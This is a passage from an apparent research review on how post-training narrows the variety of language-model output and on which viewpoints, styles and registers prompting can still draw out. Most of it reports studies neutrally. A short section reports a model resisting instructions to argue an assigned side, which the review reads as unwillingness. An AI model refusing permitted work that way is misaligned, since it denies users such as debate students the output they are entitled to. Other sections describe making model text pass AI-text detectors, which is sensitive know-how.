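Variety can be easier to restore when it concerns one detail. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* covers 44,782 stories by 20 models that overused names such as Elara and Elias. Two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3 per cent of the time. Banning the common names in the prompt made the models overuse new ones and more than halved the share of names that real people have. A longer procedure worked much better. The model first wrote a story with blanks for the names, then used verbalized sampling to suggest sets of names,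 while a program counted the names and favoured the least used. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4 per cent, and most of the improvement came without the counter. But a name, unlike a plot or a tone of voice, can be swapped without changing the rest of the story.

### Removing the chat template

Removing the chat template, the markers that make a prompt look like a chat, restores some of the lost variety. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. Removing it increased variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. On a set of short stories, Llama 3 8B's semantic variety doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Even plain "user" and "assistant" labels, with no special markers, made the answers less varied than the instruction alone.

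One of the five models, a version of Tülu 3, had been through SFT but not DPO. The template made its answers less varied on eight of the nine tasks, so preference tuning can't be the whole explanation. More likely, models learn during SFT to associate the template with a certain kind of answer. The weights are the same with and without the template, so the tuned model can still produce the more varied answers.

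Chat users can't remove the chat template, and neither can developers if the company's interface accepts only messages with roles. The model can still produce an answer that appears only without the template, but people who don't run the weights themselves may have no practical way to get it.

Removing the template also lowers performance. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned, the score on following formatting instructions fell from 0.31 to 0.16 and the score on school maths fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Answers written with the template had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions, than answers written without it, even when a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers for each format.

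Yun and colleagues then kept the template and asked the model to be creative, which a chat user can also do. The table compares the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two rows show semantic variety, and the others show how evenly the answers were spread over topics, places or titles.

| Task | With template | Template plus request for creativity | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
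| Stories from writing prompts | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Short everyday stories | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| News topics | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Travel destinations | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Book titles | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

The request restored almost all the variety in news topics and made destinations more varied than they were originally. It barely increased the variety of stories, and it made book recommendations more repetitive, perhaps because the model associated creativity with a few particular titles. The model was very small and the request was vague, so a larger model with a more specific prompt might do much better.

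### Different wording for the same exercises

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, tested whether prompts for variety change what an answer does as well as its wording. They had six models write maths problems and comments on student essays, then compared the results with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. Besides asking directly, they tried verbalized sampling and a request for 20 answers reflecting "diverse instructional values".

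These prompts reduced the overlap in wording between answers by 33.6 per cent for the two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but had no significant effect for the four open-weight models. This again suggests that more capable models benefit more. Some of the improvement was superficial, since 25 to 51 per cent of the frontier models' gain in maths disappeared when the researchers replaced names, variables and numbers with placeholders.

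They also classified each problem by what a student had to do. Problems that only required a calculation made up 49 per cent of the human set and 81 per cent of the models' output. The prompts for variety lowered the models' figure to 64 per cent, closing about half the gap. But problems in which students had to find the flaw in someone's reasoning, connect two representations or create their own problem stayed about as rare as before. When asked directly, the models had produced each of the first two kinds less than 1 per cent of the time.

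The essay comments changed even less. Requests for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, made up 48 per cent of the teachers' comments and 73 per cent of the models'. The prompts for variety reduced such comments by only 9 per cent. Retraining two of the smaller models on human examples did not broaden the range of maths problems either.

None of this shows that the rare problems are unreachable. Tan and colleagues asked for variety in general, and their results do not include a test in which someone asks for a problem with a mistake to find. GPT-5.2 could very probably write one if a teacher asked, and a one-sentence request would probably be enough. But the model will rarely suggest that kind of problem unprompted, so teachers who don't think to ask will rarely see one, which is an important fault in its default behaviour.

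### Several views in one long answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) raise a different objection in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that the missing answers are still present, because tuned models combine what a base model says across several answers into one longer answer. They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different views appear in different answers, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several views. In their view, the material that tuning does drop is mostly useless.

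One study sampled five answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, using 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, the average answer length rose from 37 to 412 after tuning, and answers to the same question became about twice as similar. For the open-ended requests, GPT-4 judged how helpful each base model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. Base model answers with content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful.

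GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the controversial questions by stance. Most of the base model's answers were either yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. For a reader who wants to know the arguments, one answer that covers both sides is probably more useful than five short ones that disagree.

A balanced essay doesn't serve someone well who needs the case against an airport for a debate. Its paragraph of objections contains some of the right arguments, but it isn't a speech, and it may lack the conviction that makes a speech work. Lake and colleagues showed that a base model, given examples and a summary of the chat model's answer, could write something very similar to that answer. This is evidence that the tuned model's answers were reachable from the base model. Users of tuned models need to know whether the base model's answers are still reachable from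 the tuned model, and the study did not test whether the chat model would argue for one side when asked.

Later work supports part of the argument. The split between mistakes and real narrowing in Olmo 3 confirms that tuning removes a lot of unwanted material, and the success of verbalized sampling suggests that tuned models retain more than their default answers show. But gathering views into one answer can't explain every case. Tan and colleagues told the models to put only one main activity in each maths problem and one topic in each comment, so a longer answer couldn't include the missing kinds. Similarly, one story can't contain all the others a model might have told. Tan and colleagues compared the models' output with human writing, not with base models' output, so their result doesn't show that tuning caused the gap.

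### Which kinds of variety prompts recover

Prompting most clearly increases variety in things that a model can easily list, such as US states, news topics, destinations and names for characters. Prompts can also produce jokes, poems and stories that differ more in meaning, especially with capable models. They are less reliable at changing how a piece of writing works. Asking a small model for creativity barely changed its stories, and asking much larger models for diverse teaching barely made the rarest kinds of exercise more common.

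All these prompts were general requests for variety. A user who wants a particular viewpoint or style can name it, describe it or paste in an example, which may work even when a general request fails. A specific request can also fail when a general one succeeds, because the model may offer twenty different options without including the one the user wants. Testing whether an output is reachable therefore requires choosing it first and then trying to prompt the model to produce it.

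## Viewpoints that become hard to elicit

Viewpoints are easier to test than most outputs because a prompt can name the one it wants, such as the case against a new airport. A researcher tells the model to take a position and checks whether the reply does. Such studies seem to disagree about the effect of tuning. Some find that models take a requested position less reliably after tuning, and others find that they do so more reliably. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to do.

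### Early tests with opinion polls

The best-known early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared nine models' answers to 1,498 US opinion poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With no group named in the prompt, the base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.774 for liberals. The scores for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, were 0.661 and 0.721. The tuned model matched both groups less well, partly because it typically gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single answer, while people within any group disagree.

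The researchers then named one of 22 groups in the prompt and asked 500 of the most contentious questions. They tried three ways of naming the group, including an instruction to pretend to belong to it, and counted whichever worked best on each question. Most models' answers moved only modestly closer to the named group's. The improvement was usually similar for every group, so the groups that the models had matched worst were still matched less well than the others.

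Some of this may be a measurement problem, because the scores came from the probabilities of the answer letters. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), GPT-4 estimated how named groups had answered surveys. The average distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, was 0.550 using the letter probabilities, 0.278 when GPT-4 wrote out 30 answers in a row, and 0.229 when it stated the percentages. Guessing that every answer was equally common would have scored 0.363, which is better than the letter probabilities but worse than the other two methods. GPT-4 therefore knew a good deal about these groups that its letter probabilities did not reflect.

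The limit may also have come partly from the prompts. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) used the same polls and left the models' weights unchanged, but replaced the written description of a person with learned vectors. They improved on their best baselines by 57 to 77 per cent.

A model that poorly matches a group's spread of answers may still be able to give a user a conservative argument. That takes only one good reply, and these studies did not test whether the models could produce one.

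### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues isolated the effect of training by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. In one, a traveller can either fix every detail beforehand or decide things along the way, and the choice reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

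For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, for twelve runs per method and setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini is a finished commercial model, so not every run started from a base model. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, out of training, which left 1,536 for testing.

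Each model took three tests at several points during training:

- The default test gives the question and its two answers, with no hint about which side to take.
- The steering test adds a system prompt that describes one end of the dimension as a principle and orders the model to follow it "without exception". The model passes a question only if it picks the matching answer for each end in turn.
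- The recognition test gives the same description and asks which answer fits it, adding that this is not a question about the model's own preference. Again, the model has to be right for both ends.

A model that chose at random would pass the steering or recognition test on about a quarter of the questions, and one that always chose the same side would pass on none.

The researchers also removed the two answer choices and asked the models to respond in their own words. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each response from 1 to 7 according to which end it favoured. This test matters more for ordinary users, who rarely ask a chatbot to reply with A or B.

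### The default moves first

The table shows how SFT changed Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs. In the second column, 4 is balanced and 7 is entirely on the trained side. In the last column, 7 means the response fully took the opposing side, as instructed.

| Training updates | Default, own words | Steering test passed | Told to take the opposing side, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 88% | 6.28 |
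| 48 | 5.54 | 27% | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End of training | 6.09 | 0.9% | 5.12 |

After 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the training questions, the models' default answers had already made most of their shift, but their written responses still followed the opposing instruction almost as well as before. This weakened with further training. After 1,314 updates, the models chose the trained side's answer on almost every question regardless of the instruction, but their written responses still leaned slightly towards the side they had been told to take. GPT-4.1 mini's written responses followed the opposing instruction well for longer, until the last two checkpoints, although the researchers scored only 75 responses at each.

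The effect spread well beyond the training topics. On questions about work and family, which the models had never trained on, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side 99 per cent of the time by default and passed the steering test on about 1 per cent of them. In all five dimensions where a model had a clear original leaning, steerability fell faster when training pushed against that leaning.

The multiple-choice test is stricter than its figures suggest. It counts a question as a failure whenever the requested answer is the less likely of the two, even at 49 per cent, so it resembles greedy decoding. The researchers also made only one fixed request per question, without examples or follow-up messages. A user who pasted in a few collectivist answers might have had much more success. The written responses are better evidence of what users would experience, and they show a real but much smaller loss.

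### Weaker penalties and longer training

The DPO runs show most clearly that the same training data can have the same effect on a model's default view but leave the opposing view either easy or hard to elicit. The default became almost completely one-sided at every setting of β, where a larger β again means a weaker penalty. But the models passed the steering test more than 80 per cent of the time at a β of 0.5 and less than 25 per cent of the time at a β of 20.

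The results for RLHF were less clear-cut. The table shows the final RLHF models when raters were unanimous. The reward gaps in these runs were small, typically 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the β values are not comparable with those for DPO.

| β | Trained side chosen by default | Probability given to the two answer letters | Usable written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 41% | 93% |
| 10 | 57% | 13% | 69% |
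| 50 | 90% | 41% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 41% | 67% |

In multiple choice, steerability fell at every β, and faster when the penalty was weaker, as with DPO. In written responses, it depended instead on how long the models were trained. All the models ended between 4.30 and 5.50 on the seven-point scale, down from 6.28, and those with strong penalties ended lowest. Steerability was 4.31 at a β of 10 and 5.38 at a β of 1,000.

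The last two columns suggest that general damage to the model could explain some of the lost steerability. The starting model gave the answer letters more than 90 per cent of its probability, so a model that gives them 13 per cent has changed in some way that has little to do with culture. At two of the four settings in the table, about a third of the written responses were malformed, though the averages exclude them. The RLHF was also unusual, because the model never wrote its own replies during training and only shifted probability between two supplied sentences. The evidence that a weaker penalty makes a viewpoint harder to reach therefore comes mainly from DPO.

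Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. With 25 per cent reversed and a β of 1,000, the default matched the majority's preference 93 per cent of the time, about the same as with unanimous raters. The reward model had learned the majority's general preference and applied it to nearly every question, including most of the reversed ones. With 45 per cent reversed, the default matched the majority's preference 70 per cent of the time.

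### Cannot or will not

Dierking and colleagues use the recognition test to distinguish two kinds of steering failure. They label a failure "won't" if the model recognises both sides but doesn't follow the instruction, and "can't" if it also fails the recognition test.

Most failures reflected inability rather than unwillingness. As Llama 3.1's steering score fell from 88 to 0.9 per cent, its recognition score fell from 76 to 11 per cent. Only a small share of questions passed the recognition test but failed the steering test.

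The models probably still know what collectivism means. Their recognition score was 11 per cent, while a model that had forgotten would be guessing and would score about 25 per cent. To score well below that, a model has to keep choosing the same side, which would happen if training had taught it to pick the individualist answer whenever it saw such a pair, whatever the question was. That habit would make it fail both tests even if its understanding were intact. In the written responses, the models could also still argue for the opposing side when told to, which requires some idea of what that side is.

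A second experiment also counts against a simple causal link. The researchers repeated the SFT runs on 719 political questions from Pew surveys, on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before training, the model gave the liberal answer 82 per cent of the time. It passed the steering test on 46 per cent of the held-out questions and the recognition test on 13 per cent. On at least a third of the questions, then, it followed both instructions without passing the recognition test. After training towards either group, steering fell to 31 per cent while recognition rose to 33 per cent. If steering depended on what the recognition test measures, the two should not have moved in opposite directions.

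On the cultural questions, a little extra training on recognition alone restored steering and left the default mostly in place. This is good evidence that the models had not permanently lost the opposing view. However, the two prompts are worded similarly, and Dierking and colleagues accept that learning one task may have carried over to the other. They do not claim to have shown that lost recognition causes lost steerability, so "can't" is best read as a label for a pattern of test results.

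These experiments show that one-sided training can make a viewpoint harder to elicit, but not how often this happens in commercial models. Real post-training mixes many aims, and much of it rewards a model for doing what the user asked. In these experiments, the same side counted as correct for every training question, and no question came with an instruction to take the other side. Each setting was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

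### Drawing out knowledge and overriding a habit

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loss in released models. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks. In a typical task, the model sees several of one person's survey answers and has to predict the next one.

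Examples in a prompt can serve two purposes. Film reviews labelled as positive or negative only draw out something the model can already do, and each review has one right label. Examples of how a particular person votes, rates jokes or writes emails require the model to set aside what it would normally expect and follow the examples. Pasting in Barry's old emails to get his plain style serves the second purpose.

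On the second kind of task, the tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Most of the others showed no significant difference. Two of the 7 improvements came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning teaches. On ordinary tests of ability, given in the same format with examples, the tuned models did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Their lower accuracy on the second kind of task was therefore not due to a general inability to learn from examples.

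The losses in accuracy were often small. On one set of questions from the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent, but the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22 per cent to less than 2. The tuned model still ranked the right answer first almost as often, but when it was wrong, it gave the right answer so little probability that a user sampling several replies would rarely see it. For Llama, the mean fell only from about 21 per cent to 17, so such a large drop is not an inevitable result of tuning.

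Sorensen and colleagues tried three prompt formats on the tuned models and kept the best, to avoid understating the models' performance. They offer several possible explanations for the loss, including strong tendencies that examples cannot override and too much training on tasks with one correct answer. They didn't test these explanations, and the loss could come from any stage of post-training.

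### Models that became easier to steer

An earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024), found the opposite trend. Models wrote statements from the point of view of a person with a given opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported that opinion, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters.

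Llama 2 models tuned with SFT alone supported the requested opinion 81.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for those tuned with DPO and 90.3 per cent for those tuned with RLHF. The RLHF figure is hard to interpret because those models came from Meta and had different training data from the rest. The DPO result is firmer because the SFT and DPO models belong to the same family, Tülu 2, and at both sizes the DPO version did better for every type of persona. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following in general.

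The gains were uneven. RLHF helped most with opinions common among liberals and women. All the models also had more trouble with what the study calls incongruous personas, whose opinion is less common in their group. On average they were 9.7 per cent less steerable towards these, and on political topics the gap was wider:

| Model | Typical political persona | Incongruous political persona |
|---|---|---|
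| Tülu 2 7B, SFT | 90.0% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 2 7B, DPO | 93.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 94.1% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0% | 83.5% |

When these models failed, they often gave the group's stereotypical opinion instead of the one requested. Preference tuning did not cause this weakness, since the SFT model had it too, and DPO reduced the failures for both kinds of persona. But the weakness affects many people, since the researchers' analysis of Pew data found that 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

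The more steerable models also wrote less varied statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most steerable and had by far the lowest semantic variety, 0.186 compared with 0.535 for the 70B version of Tülu 2 with SFT alone. A user could almost always get a statement in favour of gun control, but the statements would tend to be very similar.

A model's default answer barely predicted which opinion it would express more easily on request. Liu and colleagues compared each model's own multiple-choice answer with the side it was easier to steer towards, and the two agreed 51.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. This matches the finding of the DPO experiment, but in models that had been through ordinary training.

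### How the findings fit together

These results don't contradict each other, because each study compared different models on a different task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) helps to connect them. It tested base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on 59 Pew questions about economics. In one task, a model answered an interviewer in its own words as a member of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and the researchers added up many such interviews. In the other, the model directly stated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

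The base models did better in the interviews for every group. For the larger Olmo 3, the distance from real people's answers was 0.274 for the base model and 0.427 for the post-trained one, on the same 0-to-1 scale that Meister and colleagues used. The post-trained versions were generally better at stating the percentages, and the larger Olmo's distance fell from 0.223 to 0.185. Post-training therefore improved the model's knowledge of what Republicans think, or at least its ability to report it, but made its imitation Republicans less like real ones.

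The imitations were still recognisably Republican, but exaggerated. Post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70 per cent of their real size. Post-trained models also repeated themselves far more from one interview to the next, even though the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model is always a helpful assistant playing a Republican, which makes the performance less varied. They acknowledge that post-training might just make outputs less random, without any assistant character involved.

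| Study | What the researchers compared | What the model had to do | Effect of more tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dierking and colleagues | One model before and after one-sided training | Choose or argue for the opposing side | Much worse at choosing, somewhat worse at arguing |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Base and finished models | Predict answers from examples | Often less accurate, usually overconfident |
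| Liu and colleagues | SFT models and preference-tuned ones | Write a statement supporting a named opinion | More reliable, less varied |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Base and finished models | Answer as one member of a group | Less lifelike, with exaggerated group differences |

The easiest viewpoint to elicit is an opinion named in the prompt, because any statement on that side counts as success. Ordinary preference tuning also rewards models for following instructions, so it can make such opinions easier to elicit even as it narrows the range of opinions models give by default. When Dierking and colleagues instead trained on only one side, with no instructions to take the other, requests for the other side became much less effective.

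A particular person's outlook is harder to elicit, because the model has to pick up a pattern of views that may not fit any familiar type. Suppose a user asks for a speech against an airport by a conservative farmer who cares about birds and distrusts environmental groups. A tuned model's speech will almost certainly oppose the airport, but it may turn the farmer into a standard conservative or a standard environmentalist. A user who doesn't notice will think the request succeeded.

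### Recent commercial models

Tests suggest that most commercial models readily take the side a prompt assigns them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The prompts described conflicts between two values, such as a government plan to prevent terrorism by collecting everyone's data. Each model responded once with no role, once as someone who favours one of the values, such as a security official, and once as someone who opposes it, such as a civil-rights activist.

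For each model and each of ten values, the researchers checked whether support was highest in the favourable role, lower with no role and lowest in the opposing one. This held in 93 of 100 cases, with ties in another 4. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed this order for all ten values. The test is lenient, since a model passes by moving in the right direction, however slightly. When the prompts asked for a negative view of a value, some values were harder to shift than others.

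*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes a similar result from Batzner and colleagues, who had six commercial models play the leaders of German parliamentary groups and respond to 418 statements from voting-advice questionnaires. The models shifted towards the positions of whichever party they were playing.

Models differ in how far prompts can shift the values they express. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted ten models to embrace or reject various values, strongly or slightly. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifted a lot in both directions, even when told to reject concern for other people. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted much less, especially when told to reject a value.

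Claude Sonnet 4 also stood out for resisting steering in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026). When told explicitly to argue for government authority, its average endorsement of limits on rights was only 2.4, close to Gemma 3 27B's 2.27 with no such instruction. Gemma was the easiest model to steer despite its low default. Claude resisted more in English than in the other languages compared, which the researchers think may reflect more safety training in English.

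This looks much more like unwillingness than inability. A model as capable as Claude Sonnet 4 can surely tell which answer favours the government, although the study didn't test this. If resistance does depend on the language of the request, users can also still get the view by asking in Romanian. Whether Anthropic should want that resistance is a separate question, since a student preparing for a debate and a propagandist might type the same request.

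These tests cannot show what commercial models lost in training without the base versions for comparison. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 stated group opinions more accurately than any other model they tried, with a distance of 0.142, but they did not ask it to answer as a member of a group.

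## Styles, registers and characters that become hard to elicit

A style is harder to ask for than a viewpoint. Someone can request the case against an airport in one sentence, but few people can describe their own way of writing that easily, so they have to paste in examples or settle for a word like "casual". Style is also harder to score, and researchers mostly rely on programs that recognise authors or tell human writing from a model's. Many studies find that tuned models do badly on these tests, but few include a base model's results on the same test, so most cannot show that tuning is the cause.

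### One person's writing

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick up an ordinary person's style from examples. It used texts by 400 people: 150 email writers at the energy company Enron, 50 journalists, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. A model received five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, which it had to write in that person's style. The summary gave the content but not the wording, so the model could not succeed by copying. All six models tested were tuned, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

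Wang and colleagues scored the imitations in four ways:

- Verification: a program judged whether the imitation and the author's real text came from the same person.
- Attribution: a program named the five likeliest authors, and the imitation passed if the right one was among them.
- Style profile: a formula compared countable features of the imitation, such as the kinds of words it used, with the author's usual habits.
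- Detection: GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, judged whether a person had written the text.

The table gives the results for verification. Only four of the models also did the task without examples.

| Kind of text | Program's accuracy on human texts | Imitations accepted, five examples | Imitations accepted, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 89% | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 89% | 96–97% | 85–86% |
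| Reddit posts | 88% | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 91% | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The high scores for news and emails are weaker evidence than they seem, because the program accepted at least 85 per cent of these texts even when the model had seen none of the author's writing. It was probably responding largely to the subject matter. Attribution is more informative for emails. The program named the right author for 27 to 29 per cent of the imitated emails when the model had no examples and 56 to 62 per cent when it had five, compared with 80 per cent for real emails. Some of the gain may come from names and sign-offs in the examples, but the result still supports advising Barry to paste in some old emails.

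Imitated blog posts did worst on verification. But in a follow-up with three of the models, they were closer to the right blogger's style profile than to other bloggers' 83 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for real posts. Both results could be true if the models moved towards the right blogger's style but not far enough to pass as that blogger. GPTZero's results fit this explanation. It classified less than 1 per cent of GPT-4o's blog imitations as human writing, and 19 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, although Wang and colleagues suspect that it is especially good at detecting GPT models.

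Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the target made the imitations worse, perhaps because similar examples show less of a person's range. Attribution for emails fell from 69 to 36 per cent. Adding the first few dozen words of the real text to the prompt raised the share of blog imitations that GPTZero accepted as human from 9 to 22 per cent, but the share that the verification program matched to the blogger fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

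The study had no base model for comparison, so these failures can't be put down to tuning.

### Replies on social media

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with published weights, including four base models and five tuned ones. All but one were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users or, on Bluesky, groups of similar accounts. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the models' replies from human ones. Half the texts were human, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

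GPT-4o wrote a description of each user from their past replies. When the prompt contained only this description, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model. The researchers then added more help in steps.

| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding a description of the user to a plain request | None, or a slight rise |
| Adding ten of the user's own replies | Down about 2 to 6 points |
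| Adding related posts by the same user | Down about 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning the model on users' replies | Mixed, with the most benefit for tuned models |
| Writing 20 replies and keeping the most human-looking | Usually down another 5 to 10 points |

After all this, the classifier was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. At first, hashtags and emoji helped identify many of the models' replies on X. Better prompts largely fixed those, and average word length became the main clue. Toxicity remained a strong clue throughout, and the models' use of emotional language still differed from people's, most likely because people arguing online are ruder and more emotional than the models. Copying people's hashtags therefore won't produce a hostile or exasperated register.

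The test is much stricter than most users would be. A classifier trained on thousands of replies can use small differences in word length that no reader would notice, and Barry didn't need to fool a detector to get an email he could send. On Reddit, the prompts that made replies harder to detect also lowered their median similarity in meaning to the user's real reply from 0.25 to 0.20. Choosing the most similar of 20 candidates raised it to 0.36, but this picked the same reply as selecting for the most human-looking one only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Someone who wants both the right voice and the right content may therefore need many more attempts than someone who wants only one.

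The base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families were harder to detect than the tuned models. Examples and other help in the prompt narrowed the difference but didn't remove it, as one would expect if tuning had made an ordinary online register rarer and good prompts could bring part of it back. But even with the best prompts, the classifier caught the base models' replies 75 to 85 per cent of the time, so most of the gap between models and people has some other cause. The comparison also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. Llama 3.1 8B is the cleanest pair, since the Mistral pair compares version 0.1 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

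### Continuing a text in the same register

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* covers a wider range of registers, including fiction, journalism and academic prose. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of a British text and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and used a standard linguistic method to combine them into six dimensions. One dimension runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing. Another runs from references that depend on the situation, such as "over there", to references that spell everything out. To allow for normal variation, the researchers scaled each model's shift relative to the difference between the two halves of the human texts.

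The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between two halves of the same human text. OpenAI's base model davinci-002 also did very well, particularly on references that depend on the situation, where most other models failed. Most models shifted towards dense information and explicit references. In one example, a memoirist describes how they used to say "hope so" as a kind of advance apology. Llama's base model continued in the same hesitant manner, while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

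The chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version that simply continues text differed most in fiction and were about the same in journalism and academic writing. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a base model, because the text-continuing version had also been through RLHF. Llama allows that comparison, and its tuned version failed completely on some texts, with continuations of very different originals scoring nearly the same.

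This test suited the base models, which only had to continue a document. The tuned models had to be instructed to write at least 5,000 words in the same style, and a different instruction might have worked better. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself under a short prompt. Some of what chat users take for a model's fixed style may therefore come from instructions they can't see or remove. Temperature had no systematic effect.

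In Czech, the best model's shift was about as large as the worst models' shifts in English. None of the true base models could write usable Czech, so the shift may come from a lack of Czech training data rather than from tuning.

### Surprise in fiction

A story can have the right register and still be predictable. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the beginnings of professional short stories and compared each writer's next sentence with the model's. Sui measured how surprising each sentence was by the average negative log probability that the same model assigned to its tokens. On *New Yorker* stories, the writer's sentence was typically 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising as the base model's own. Tuning widened this gap in most model families, by very different amounts.

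| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

A model tends to find its own sentences unsurprising because it has just chosen them, so these ratios may exaggerate the gap. Sui therefore treats another measure as the main evidence. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence:

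log [p(sentence, given the story so far) / p(sentence on its own)]

Human sentences scored lower on this measure too, which means that the earlier story helped less in predicting them. But the effect of tuning was much less consistent. Among the 11 pairs of base and tuned models tested on the *New Yorker* stories, tuning widened the gap in seven, narrowed it in three and left one unchanged. Tuning clearly made most of these models more certain of their own wording, but it is much less clear that it made their stories follow more predictably from what came before.

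Sui also didn't ask the models for a surprising sentence, so the experiment measured their default behaviour. A user who asks for a plot twist may well get one. More surprise doesn't guarantee a better story either, since these measures correlated only weakly with an automatic score for writing quality, at a magnitude of about 0.1.

### What a better prompt can recover

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that prompting can close part of the gap between human and model text. Nineteen people with experience in language research read texts in their native languages and tried to tell which a person had written. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, they were right 87.6 per cent of the time. Human texts contained more specific names, dates and figures, more local and religious detail, and more variation in length, structure and mood.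 The models favoured bullet points and a neutral or positive tone. In some registers, model text was already close to human text, and readers were right only about half the time on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic tweets.

The same readers then wrote new prompts in which they explained what had given the models away and asked for changes such as concrete details and less formulaic structures. When the readers repeated the test on 13 of the datasets, their accuracy averaged 72.5 per cent. The two averages cover different datasets, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell on all 13. In most of the tests, readers chose between two texts and had a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly. On that basis, the new prompts removed roughly two fifths of the readers' advantage over guessing.

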